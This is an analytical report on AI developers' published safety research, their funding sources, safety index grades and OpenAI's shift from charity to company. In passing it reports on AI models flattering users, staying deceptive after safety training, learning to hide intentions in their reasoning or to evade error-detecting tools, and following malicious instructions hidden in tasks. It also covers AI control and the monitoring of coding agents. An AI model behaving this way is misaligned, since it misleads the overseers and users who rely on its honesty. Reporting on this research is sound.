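Outsiders can't check how much computing power a developer gives to safety, but they can read its papers. Several groups have counted those papers by topic. The counts show what safety research the developers choose to publish, and provide a rough test of the theory that profit-seeking companies favour safety work with a commercial use.

### Eighty papers and the reasons for writing them

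*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, found by searching the companies' websites and a large online archive of preprints. It includes only papers about making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or help with large-scale misuse, and puts each in the one category that fits it best.

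They also asked what a company would gain from each kind of research. It might improve the company's reputation with customers and future staff, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. The table summarizes their answers.

| Research area | Papers | Commercial reasons to do it | Commercial reasons not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback: training models on people's judgements, or on another AI's | 31 | Makes models more helpful and less offensive | Some methods need years more work |
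| Interpretability: working out what happens inside a model | 19 | Impresses potential recruits, may lead to better models | Customers hardly notice, and it could hasten strict rules |
| Robustness: behaving acceptably on strange or hostile inputs | 10 | Avoids embarrassment, opens high-stakes markets | Can lower peak performance |
| Safety evaluations: testing for dangerous properties | 9 | Regulators want them, and companies can shape the tests | Failing a test looks bad |
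| Power-seeking: whether models try to gain resources or influence | 3 | Few until models do it | Limits could make AI agents less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | Makes models dependable enough for new markets | Some of the work is very theoretical |
| Safety by design: alternatives to today's methods, some with mathematical guarantees | 2 | Few in the near future | Safer systems may be less capable at first |
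| Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Helps with privacy law and misuse | Adds little to usefulness |
| Model organisms: building misaligned models on purpose, to study them | 1 | Few | Could alarm the public and help prove negligence |
| Multi-agent safety: risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | Useful as agents spread | Nobody knows whom to blame for a failure |
| Control: preventing harm even if a model is misaligned | 0 | Could make risky models usable | Suggests that the company distrusts its product |

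Incentives predict fairly well which areas have the most and fewest papers. Developers have strong commercial reasons to study human feedback, which has the most papers, while the five areas with the fewest have five papers in total. Delaney and colleagues also expected companies to prefer the parts of human-feedback research that bring benefits quickly. Training on people's ratings improves a chatbot now, whereas "debate", in which two AI systems argue and a person judges, is far from ready, though it might one day help people supervise systems that know more than they do. The impatient investor in the example of the developer with 100 researchers would also favor the research with quicker benefits.

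Commercial incentives explain interpretability research less well, since it has 19 papers but only indirect benefits. Anthropic wrote most of them, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's history and values may be a better explanation. Customers would pay for a model that doesn't mislead them, yet there are only three papers on honesty. Companies may keep such valuable work to themselves, or some of it may be in the human-feedback category. The count of zero for multi-agent safety is partly due to the search method, which missed relevant DeepMind papers. One was *Melting Pot 2.0*, whose title contains none of the search terms.

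This is a weak test because the same three people counted the papers and judged the incentives. Anyone who knows that a topic has 31 papers can think of reasons why companies would like it. Predictions about later research are a better test.

### Which predictions held up

Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to remain unattractive to companies, although they thought Anthropic might continue its work on model organisms. They were too pessimistic about model organisms. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), researchers at all three companies now mentor outsiders on the topic through MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Companies may be interested because a deliberately misaligned model lets them check whether their safety methods work before a release. The index doesn't list multi-agent safety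 or safety by design among the mentoring topics, so those two predictions may have been right.

They correctly expected companies to take up AI control if outside researchers showed it was promising. All three companies now offer mentoring on it, and OpenAI uses a similar method, in which one of its strongest models reviews the actions and written reasoning of AI coding agents inside the company and alerts staff to suspicious actions.

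Companies haven't lost interest in interpretability, but some of the work has changed. In December 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its ambition to reverse-engineer whole neural networks and turned to methods whose progress it could measure on practical tasks. The team gave the scientific reasons that its most useful results had come from a very incomplete understanding of models, and that faster AI progress had created better tasks to test methods on. The change also happens to favour work that produces useful results sooner.

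### The count up to 2026

The Future of Life Institute has extended a list of safety papers that Zach Stein-Perlman compiled for AI Lab Watch, his project monitoring AI companies. The list includes work relevant to extreme risks. It leaves out papers on hallucinations (a model's confident false statements), as well as the reports that companies publish with new models.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
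|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three leading developers published 34 safety papers in 2024 and 38 in 2025, a rise of 12%, and Anthropic accounted for all of the growth. This was slower than the growth of the field, as the number of papers at four big machine-learning conferences rose by 36% over the same year, from 11,421 to 15,501, according to figures in *Whose Safety?* (2026). In the first five months of 2026, the three companies published at a pace that would give 48 papers in a full year. But the institute took over the list of papers from Stein-Perlman in mid-2025 and may choose papers differently.

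A developer's source of funding explains little of the variation in this table. Investors funded both Anthropic, which published 46 papers, and xAI, which published none. Google and Meta both fund AI from their own revenue, but Google DeepMind published more than four times as many papers as Meta. DeepSeek had no outside investors in this period and published no safety papers.

### Companies compared with universities

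Delaney and colleagues looked only at research for building safer models. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, included research on how AI behaves once people are using it, and compared companies with universities. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from six American universities: Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington. Keywords and a language model picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and a language model then sorted these into eight categories:

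- testing and evaluation
- alignment
- risks and model traits after release
- ethics and bias
- safety of AI agents
- interpretability and transparency
- policy and governance
- privacy and security

If a paper had four authors and two worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper.

Companies concentrated their research on alignment and testing, while universities did almost all the research on bias. Strauss and colleagues used two AI systems to assess the testing papers. By those systems' estimates, only about 15 to 35% of the papers dealt seriously with models in real use, and the proportion was similar for companies and universities. Only four papers in the collection covered content moderation and filtering, although developers rely on both. No paper covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, though plaintiffs had already alleged in lawsuits that Character.AI's chatbots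 encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers for words connected with high-risk uses and harms, and found them in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. They conclude that companies severely neglect these risks, but the results are more mixed when broken down by topic. The table shows each topic's share of all the generative AI papers from companies (1,527 after dividing up the credit) or universities (3,578).

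| Topic | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as hallucinations and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
| Flattery, persuasion and addictiveness | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) |
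| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |

Companies devoted twice as large a share of their publications to accuracy as universities did, and about a third as large a share to misinformation. The theory of uncaptured value would predict this, because wrong answers harm paying customers, while misinformation mostly harms other people. However, the numbers are small, and the overall gap between 4% and 6% comes entirely from medicine, misinformation and finance. Companies were slightly ahead on the other five topics combined.

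The medical and financial papers are also poor evidence of neglect. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the financial ones counted as safety and reliability research. A paper on summarising clinicians' notes, for example, would match the search without being about harm. Universities may also write more medical papers because many of them have hospitals.

By the broad definition, safety and reliability made up a larger share of company papers (16%) than of university papers (12%). Using other totals from the same study, the shares are 20% and 14%. Either way, companies don't seem to publish proportionally less safety research than universities. Their papers are also cited more, averaging 78 citations compared with 22 for university papers.

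Even companies that study harms in everyday use have a reason to avoid publishing on them. Their records of what users ask and how models respond could help someone sue them. Liability normally gives companies a reason to prevent harm, but it can also discourage them from documenting it. Strauss and colleagues propose giving accredited auditors and academics access to some of these records, with legal protection for companies that share them.

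### What companies hold back

Companies' share of published AI research has been falling for some time. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* finds that the industry-funded share of AI papers rose from less than 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020, then fell by 14%. Strauss and colleagues found that generative AI papers declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at DeepMind. Several universities also published less, so growing secrecy may not fully explain the decline.

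Researchers have described stricter publication rules at three of the largest developers, mostly in anonymous accounts to the press.

**Google DeepMind.** Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others or that described weaknesses in OpenAI's models. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that some papers were delayed by up to six months and that managers blocked others. DeepMind replied that it still shares hundreds of papers a year, according to TipRanks.

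Huang and Weinberg reported in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* that FAIR, Meta's long-standing research laboratory, had to put its work through an extra review before publication. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* says that LeCun, then Meta's best-known AI scientist, considered stepping down, partly over another scientist's promotion. Heise's *FAIR* quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying "we have not prevented researchers from publishing".

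Four people told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. OpenAI said it had only widened the economic team's scope, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Miles Brundage, a senior policy researcher who left in October 2024, had said it was "hard for me to publish on all the topics that are important to me", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Fortune (2024) reported that Sam Altman had rebuked a board member, Helen Toner, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI. Fortune also reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described a "chilling effect" on people there who wanted to publish on the risks of very advanced AI.

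These accounts mostly come from people unhappy enough to talk to reporters, but they are consistent with what outsiders can see. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the most capable models are also the least transparent, and that developers increasingly withhold training code, the amount of training data and model size. According to Stanford HAI, transparency fell in 2025 after improving the year before, and leading developers rarely report results from tests of qualities such as fairness.

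Google and Meta had shareholders long before they tightened their rules on publishing research. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, when the company's owners wanted a profit just as they do now. The type of owner has not changed since then, but research results have become much more valuable to competitors.

### Bad news that companies publish

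Developers do publish some results that reflect badly on their own products. For example, OpenAI recently reported a mistake in how it had trained some models it had already released. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of bad intentions. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to hide those intentions, so OpenAI advises developers to be careful about rewarding such reasoning. It then discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of the released models. OpenAI fixed the mistake and said it found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become less informative, according to the Future of Life Institute.

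Anthropic researchers published evidence that human feedback encourages models to flatter people. People sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one, and so did the models that stood in for people during training. In another Anthropic study, researchers trained models to be deceptive and then applied standard safety training, but the models generally remained deceptive. Delaney and colleagues cite this study as an example of model organisms.

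Both Anthropic results are bad news about methods that the whole industry uses, so publishing them does little to put Anthropic at a disadvantage to its rivals. The work that DeepMind reportedly held back included unflattering comparisons between Google's models and competitors', which could lose Google customers. Companies may therefore be more open about shared problems than about their own. OpenAI's report of its grading mistake doesn't quite fit this pattern, though OpenAI also said the mistake had probably done no harm. These few cases don't show how many unfavourable results stay private.

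### What a count of papers leaves out

Counting papers gives a short note the same weight as a major study and doesn't measure whether either is right. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists research on alignment safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use. None of the listed work had gone through formal peer review, probably because AI researchers work to short deadlines. The list includes work by independent groups and a government institute, so companies aren't the only ones who skip review. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that the safety claims with the greatest consequences are the hardest for outsiders to reproduce. For example, outsiders may need access to the model and the tests to check a company's claim that its model can't help build a weapon.

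Counts also depend on which papers the compiler finds. Strauss and colleagues' collection seems to lack OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models with human feedback, which had 13,000 citations.

Companies keep some safety research private for good reasons. A paper on how a model resists attacks can help attackers, so Delaney and colleagues think companies may do more work on robustness than the ten papers they have published on it suggest.

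Selective publication can also misrepresent the mix of topics a company studies. Suppose a company completes 300 studies on capability, 60 safety studies with a commercial use and 40 without one. It publishes a third of the capability and commercially useful safety studies, which would help its competitors, and three quarters of the other safety studies. The public sees 100 capability papers and 50 safety papers, 30 of which have no commercial use. Safety appears to be a third of the company's research, although it is a quarter, and most of its safety work appears to have no commercial use, although most of it does. Something like this may already be happening. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that industry's share of papers at five AI conferences has fallen, while since 2018 its papers have explained their methods more fully than academic ones. It suggests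 that the remaining industry papers may essentially be academic research done in companies.

Engineering that makes products reliable rarely appears in these counts. Much of it is fixing faults, monitoring systems and testing each new version, which may never lead to a paper. The Future of Life Institute's list excludes even published work on hallucinations. An AI developer that finds a cheap way to stop its model from inventing facts also has a strong reason to keep the method secret, because competitors could copy it. Bell Labs described its switches and cables in detail in its own journal, but its parent company, AT&T, had a monopoly and little to fear from competitors who read it.

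### Does commercial use explain the pattern?

Much of the evidence fits the theory. Human feedback is the largest category in the early count, and companies give more attention to accuracy and less to misinformation than universities do. The main exceptions are interpretability, model organisms and control, which companies worked on even though the results had no obvious customer.

Almost any safety research could prove useful to somebody eventually, so the theory can't be tested if its defenders may count these topics as successes because they turned out to be useful. They could make that argument about control, for example, which may let a company employ AI agents that it doesn't fully trust. Delaney and colleagues tested the theory better by writing down in advance which topics companies would avoid, and they were wrong about one of the three.

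Researchers' beliefs are a rival explanation. Strauss and colleagues attribute the focus on alignment and testing partly to commercial motives and partly to a belief that the model itself could cause a catastrophe. People who believe that would study deceptive models whether or not it was profitable. Beliefs could also explain why Anthropic, whose founders worried about catastrophe from the start, publishes so much more than xAI or Mistral, which face similar commercial incentives. Delaney and colleagues left values out of their analysis, partly because they expected companies to become more driven by profit as the stakes grew.

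If investors discourage safety research that has no commercial use, that research should shrink first at the developers that now publish the most of it. Investors can hardly have that effect at DeepSeek, which had published no safety papers when they invested in June 2026.

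## Developers and institutes with other sources of money

If investors' money weakens safety work, developers funded in other ways should do more safety work. Several have been funded by a parent company's revenue or a founder's hedge fund, and governments and donors pay for some safety research directly. But there are few such organisations, and they differ in many ways besides their funding, which makes its effect hard to isolate.

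### Google DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014 and covered its losses for years. In 2019 Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, possibly one like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain.

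DeepMind's founders had little bargaining power because Google owned the shares and, as the only financier, could cut off the company's money and computing power. A founder with venture investors can look for other investors.

DeepMind has still published a lot of safety research, including 40 papers on the Future of Life Institute's list, but its promises have weakened. In the first version of its safety framework, DeepMind wrote that it "would put on hold further deployment or development" if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. In the second version it wrote only that it might do so, and it dropped the commitment from the third. The Future of Life Institute also couldn't identify anyone inside DeepMind who could stop a release against the executives' wishes.

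### Meta and xAI

Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of Meta's votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so the other shareholders can't overrule him, but they can sell their shares. Meta's share price fell by almost two thirds in 2022 while he was spending heavily on virtual reality, and that November he cut 11,000 jobs. Advertising sales had also slowed, but the share price probably played a part in the cuts.

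Meta has a smaller record of safety work than DeepMind, with nine papers on the same list and no programme of grants or mentoring for outside safety researchers. Its latest safety framework is the first to cover loss of control over AI. But under it Meta would keep developing a model that reached the most dangerous level, with safeguards, whereas under the previous version it would have stopped.

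SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 in a share deal that valued xAI at roughly $250 billion. Elon Musk runs SpaceX, so xAI's budget now depends mainly on how much of SpaceX's money he wants to spend on AI. In August 2025 xAI published numerical limits for a few dangers, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a breach of these limits to release decisions, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

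A controlling founder who wants to protect safety research from investors can do so. Neither of these founders has to obey outside shareholders, but they have used that freedom to do little safety work that outsiders can see.

### DeepSeek

Dina (2026) reports in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* that until June 2026, DeepSeek's money came entirely from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded. Liang therefore had no fund deadline to meet and no outside investors to persuade. Yet DeepSeek had published no safety papers, no safety framework and no plan for monitoring its own models inside the company, which suggests that outside investors are not the main obstacle to safety work.

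DeepSeek gives away its models and snapshots from partway through their training, which outside safety researchers can study. But anyone who downloads a model can also try to remove its safeguards.

DeepSeek raised a second round in October. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*, citing foreign press reports, puts the total at 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion). State-owned investors provided 27% of the money, venture funds 26.5% and technology companies 41.9%. The investors' joint vehicle holds 17.3% of DeepSeek, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*.

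DeepSeek has raised about 155 billion yuan in two rounds, so an outside investor who disliked its plans couldn't quickly leave it short of money. Pressure may come later, as Yicai Global notes that attention has turned to whether DeepSeek can produce commercial results that match its funding. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that Liang has repeatedly told investors he remains committed to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as people in all areas.

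### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has venture investors but no revenue and no plans to sell AI products in the near future. By July 2026 it had raised about $7 billion, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), or more than $200 million for each of the 33 people who listed it as their employer on LinkedIn. Nvidia then agreed to invest a sum that several newspapers reported as $5 billion.

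The theory of staged funding implies that venture investors want frequent proof of progress. SSI's investors have evidently been willing to wait, presumably because the possible payoff is enormous and Ilya Sutskever has an exceptional reputation. Few other founders could get such terms.

It's unclear how much this money has improved safety. SSI keeps its research secret from the public, although Nvidia got a close look at it before investing. SSI also depends increasingly on Nvidia, which is an investor and its chip supplier. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that the deal should increase SSI's computing power tenfold within a year. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that a first product might be close. If SSI starts selling a product, its research may come under commercial pressure that it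 has so far avoided.

### A nonprofit developer

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its Olmo language models with their training data and code, so other researchers can trace a model's behaviour back to the data. It also gives away WildGuard, a filter that detects harmful requests and answers. Donated money is well suited to this kind of safety research because the research is hard to sell.

The institute doesn't compete at the frontier. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised it $152 million over five years, or about $30 million a year. Nvidia's reported investment in SSI is more than 160 times that annual amount. Although the institute is a nonprofit, it still depends on financiers, because its donors, Congress or Nvidia could each cut part of its income.

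### How the AI Safety Index works

The nearest thing to a common measure of developers' safety practices is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes about twice a year. The edition of July 2026 covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June. Staff collect public documents, press reports and test results, and send each company a survey. Seven outside experts then grade the companies in six areas:

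- risk assessment
- current harms
- safety frameworks
- existential safety (plans for controlling AI more capable than people)
- governance and accountability
- information sharing

Each area has four to ten indicators, and each expert decides how much weight to give them. Not every expert grades every area. A company's score in an area is the average of the experts' grades, where an A counts as 4, a B as 3 and so on. Its overall score is the average of its six area scores.

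| Company | Score | Main source of money up to June 2026 | Country | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Investors | US | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Investors | US | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Parent company | UK, US parent | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | Its own revenue | US | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Investors | China | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | Parent company | China | No |
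| xAI | 0.65 | Investors, then SpaceX | US | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Founder's hedge fund | China | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Investors | France | No |

The Future of Life Institute isn't a neutral observer. In 2023 it organised an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. The index's indicators include whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence for now and whether it answered the institute's survey. Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, was an early investor in Anthropic, which has come first in every edition. Experts set the grades, and the institute says it chose people without conflicts of interest.

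The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest scores. Careful companies may have more to report, but a company may also get a better grade just by reporting more. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't distinguish secrecy from poor safety practice, and that it can't check most of what companies report. Public evidence can also be out of date. In July 2025 the institute still listed xAI as a benefit corporation, 14 months after xAI gave up that status.

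### Do the grades follow the money?

The five companies that relied mainly on investors' money score 1.36 on average, and the other four score 1.17. This difference of 0.19 is much smaller than the gap of 2.33 between Anthropic and Mistral, which both depended on investors, so financing explains almost none of the variation in these scores.

Using the index this way is somewhat circular, because one governance indicator is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. A company could therefore lose marks simply for how it is financed. Leaving out governance and averaging the letter grades for the other five areas gives the same order, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud tie.

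The scores track a company's home country somewhat more closely than its source of money. The five American-owned companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. The Independent reported that Chinese companies had the lowest grades in the December 2025 edition of the index. The pattern has since weakened, because xAI has fallen below two of the Chinese companies and the French company Mistral, which joined the index this year, came last. Chinese companies may also do safety work that regulators see but the public doesn't.

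Founders' aims fit the grades best. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all had founders who worried about the dangers of very powerful AI, and their average grade is 2.32, compared with 0.75 for the other six companies. If grades were unrelated to founders' aims, those three would have a 1 in 84 chance of taking the top three places. This figure is valid only if we choose the three before seeing the grades. Musk also warned about AI for years before founding xAI. Counting xAI with those three cuts the gap in average grades from 1.56 to 1.13, about the same as the gap between American and Chinese companies.

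The index also gives marks for work that worried founders value, such as research on extreme risks. A company that focused on making its chatbot accurate for hospitals would get less credit. So the grades are weak evidence of reliability, the area where customers' money should help most.

The index includes no developer that relies on donations or grants. It selects companies mainly by how capable their released models are, which excludes the Allen Institute for AI. Readers can therefore use it to compare developers funded by investors with those funded by parent companies, but not with those funded by philanthropists.

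### What governments have bought

Stanford HAI reports that government-backed AI safety institutes have spread to more countries. The British government set up the best-known one in 2023 with an initial £100 million, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute has put its funding at £66 million (about $88 million) a year, and at that rate the money SSI had raised by July would fund it for about 80 years.

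The institute tests developers' models, in some cases before release, and gives away Inspect, its software for running such tests. Its Alignment Project funds outside research on keeping AI systems under control. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the project, about a fifth of the £27 million it then had. A government institute therefore has a programme partly funded by a company whose models it tests, though the research may well be good.

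Access is a larger problem. The British institute has no legal right to examine a model before release, so it depends on developers' goodwill, which it might lose by publishing harsh results. Researchers outside government usually get much less access. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic reserves deeper access for a few testing partners, and both Anthropic and OpenAI typically offer outside safety researchers about $1,000 of free use. That may pay for a modest experiment, but it doesn't let researchers examine the model's internal workings.

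Pay is another weakness. The institute has advertised salaries of up to about £145,000 for technical staff, which is high for the British civil service but far below what a leading developer can pay in cash and shares. It therefore relies on people who will accept much lower pay to work there.

The American counterpart has had less money and been more affected by politics. Congress gave the US AI Safety Institute up to $10 million for its first year. Its first director left in February 2025, soon after the change of president. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its tasks now include defending American companies against foreign regulation.

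Later that year, the centre found that AI agents built on one of DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. The finding is useful, and no company had much reason to publish one with the same authority. But the centre's job gives it more reason to publish bad news about Chinese models than about American ones.

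A government's legal powers can matter more than its research budget. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of release. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners, at the government's request, to allow time to assess its abilities. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills now before Congress that would create a regulator within the Commerce Department to organise tests and block dangerous models. Such a regulator wouldn't have to rely on developers' goodwill for access, but it would still need staff who could understand the test results.

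### Donors who hold AI shares

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is probably the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2025 it offered $40 million for technical safety research in a single call for proposals.

One of Open Philanthropy's better investments was Redwood Research, a small nonprofit to which it gave more than $20 million between 2021 and 2023. In December 2023 Redwood published an influential early paper on AI control, which the three leading developers took up only later. This sequence roughly matches the division of labour in Aghion and colleagues' theory of early research. But the example was chosen with hindsight, and many other grants have surely produced no useful results.

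Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. If a donor has $10 billion, half of it in AI shares, and gives away 5% a year, the grants come to $500 million a year. They rise to $1 billion if the AI shares triple, and fall to $300 million if the shares lose 80% of their value. Tying grants to AI share prices makes some sense, since safety research gets more money when AI is advancing quickly. But the donor also gains if governments don't regulate AI companies, and researchers who want the next grant may hesitate to propose rules that would hurt those companies, even if the donor would welcome such proposals.

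The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, received shares worth about $130 billion when the company reorganised in October 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, it has promised an initial $25 billion for curing diseases and for "technical solutions to AI resilience". A tenth of that $25 billion would pay for the British institute for 28 years.

However, "resilience" could mean protection against cyberattacks and epidemics rather than research on controlling AI. The foundation's wealth also depends overwhelmingly on OpenAI. A 10% fall in the company's value from its October 2025 level would cost the foundation $13 billion, more than half of what it has promised to give. The foundation could pay for research that reflects badly on OpenAI, but each such grant would put its income at risk.

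### Investors who pay for safety

Some investors fund companies whose whole business is safety or reliability. Goodfire, a San Francisco start-up, sells interpretability tools. It raised $50 million in April 2025, partly from Anthropic, and $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. It has used its methods to halve how often a language model makes things up, and to look for signs of Alzheimer's disease that a medical model had learned to detect.

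Customers will pay for both, so Goodfire supports the view that investors finance reliability work when it can be sold. It also shows that interpretability, which seemed to have only indirect commercial benefits when Delaney and colleagues assessed it, can attract venture capital. The $150 million is small, though, at about 0.04% of what American AI companies raised in the first half of 2026.

A customer's needs can also divert the work from safety. Someone who buys a tool for correcting a model's mistakes may want to train the model until the tool detects none. The model may then learn to make mistakes that the tool doesn't detect.

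Irregular, an Israeli company, tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks, which is closer to safety work in the strict sense. It raised $80 million in 2025, and its customers include OpenAI and Anthropic. The tests mostly protect people with no connection to either developer, but the developers pay for them, partly because governments and large customers expect such testing.

Governments can enlarge this market without paying for it. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. This deadline gives venture investors a reason to fund auditing firms, whatever they think about AI risk. But a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can favour a lenient one. Experts on the index's panel already worry that developers' payments compromise outside testers. A regulator could assign the auditors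 instead, or pay them from a levy on all developers.

### Which comparisons are worth making

With only nine graded companies, group averages can't separate the effect of financing from those of country, founders and age. Comparing similar companies is more useful. Google and Meta are both American, get most of their revenue from advertising, and have founders who hold most of the votes. Their financing is too similar to explain much of the gap between DeepMind's safety publications and Meta's. The people who built DeepMind probably explain more, though Google also had a larger AI research organisation.

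Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). At the time, Anthropic and OpenAI relied on private investors, Google DeepMind on its parent company and Meta on its own revenue. Some of the companies explicitly made their new commitments depend on what competitors do. This fits the racing model better than any theory about one kind of investor. It doesn't rule out the profit motive, because all four were competing for customers as well as prestige.

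DeepSeek offers a rare chance to compare one developer before and after it took outside money. The index's evidence ended about two weeks before the June round closed, so its failing grade describes a company without outside investors. Liang still runs the company, so a change of leader could not explain a change in its safety work. But if DeepSeek starts to publish safety research, the cause might be its new investors, Chinese regulators, or business customers who want to know what they are buying.

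## OpenAI's move from charity to investor-funded company

Since 2015, OpenAI has raised money first through donations, then through investments with capped returns, and now through ordinary shares. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have helped run it for nearly all that time, so changes in its safety work are easier to link to its financing than differences between two companies are.

### When donations weren't enough

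Altman, Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. They announced pledges of $1 billion, but OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in donations. Musk contributed $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

The nonprofit worked on both safety and capability. It did some early research on human feedback, and in February 2019 it held back the full version of its language model, GPT-2, because people might use it to write fake news. It also built AI systems that beat professionals at a complicated video game, which took enormous computing power. In 2018 Musk emailed colleagues that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He had earlier proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, so the realistic alternative to outside investors may have been a rich parent company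 rather than more donations.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI (2019) explained that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would have to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff. The company capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment in the first round. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did couldn't vote when investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission.

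The online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* explains that OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor. Altman said in 2021 that they had fallen to single digits. But The Economist reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling in about four years.

OpenAI said in 2019 that its daily work wasn't changing and that it would develop technology rather than commercial products. Its roughly 100 employees worked on capabilities, safety and policy. Four months later Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling its technology. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any of it. In 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3.

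OpenAI's commercial work grew soon after its financing changed, but there is little sign that its safety work shrank at that point. Several safety researchers left around the end of 2020 to found Anthropic, though their leader, Dario Amodei, has denied that they left because of the Microsoft deal.

### The board dismisses Altman

On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to do so. Microsoft, which had by then promised about $13 billion, had no seat on the board and learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

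Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any employees who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept, and investors pressed for his return. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would come back under a new board. Three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

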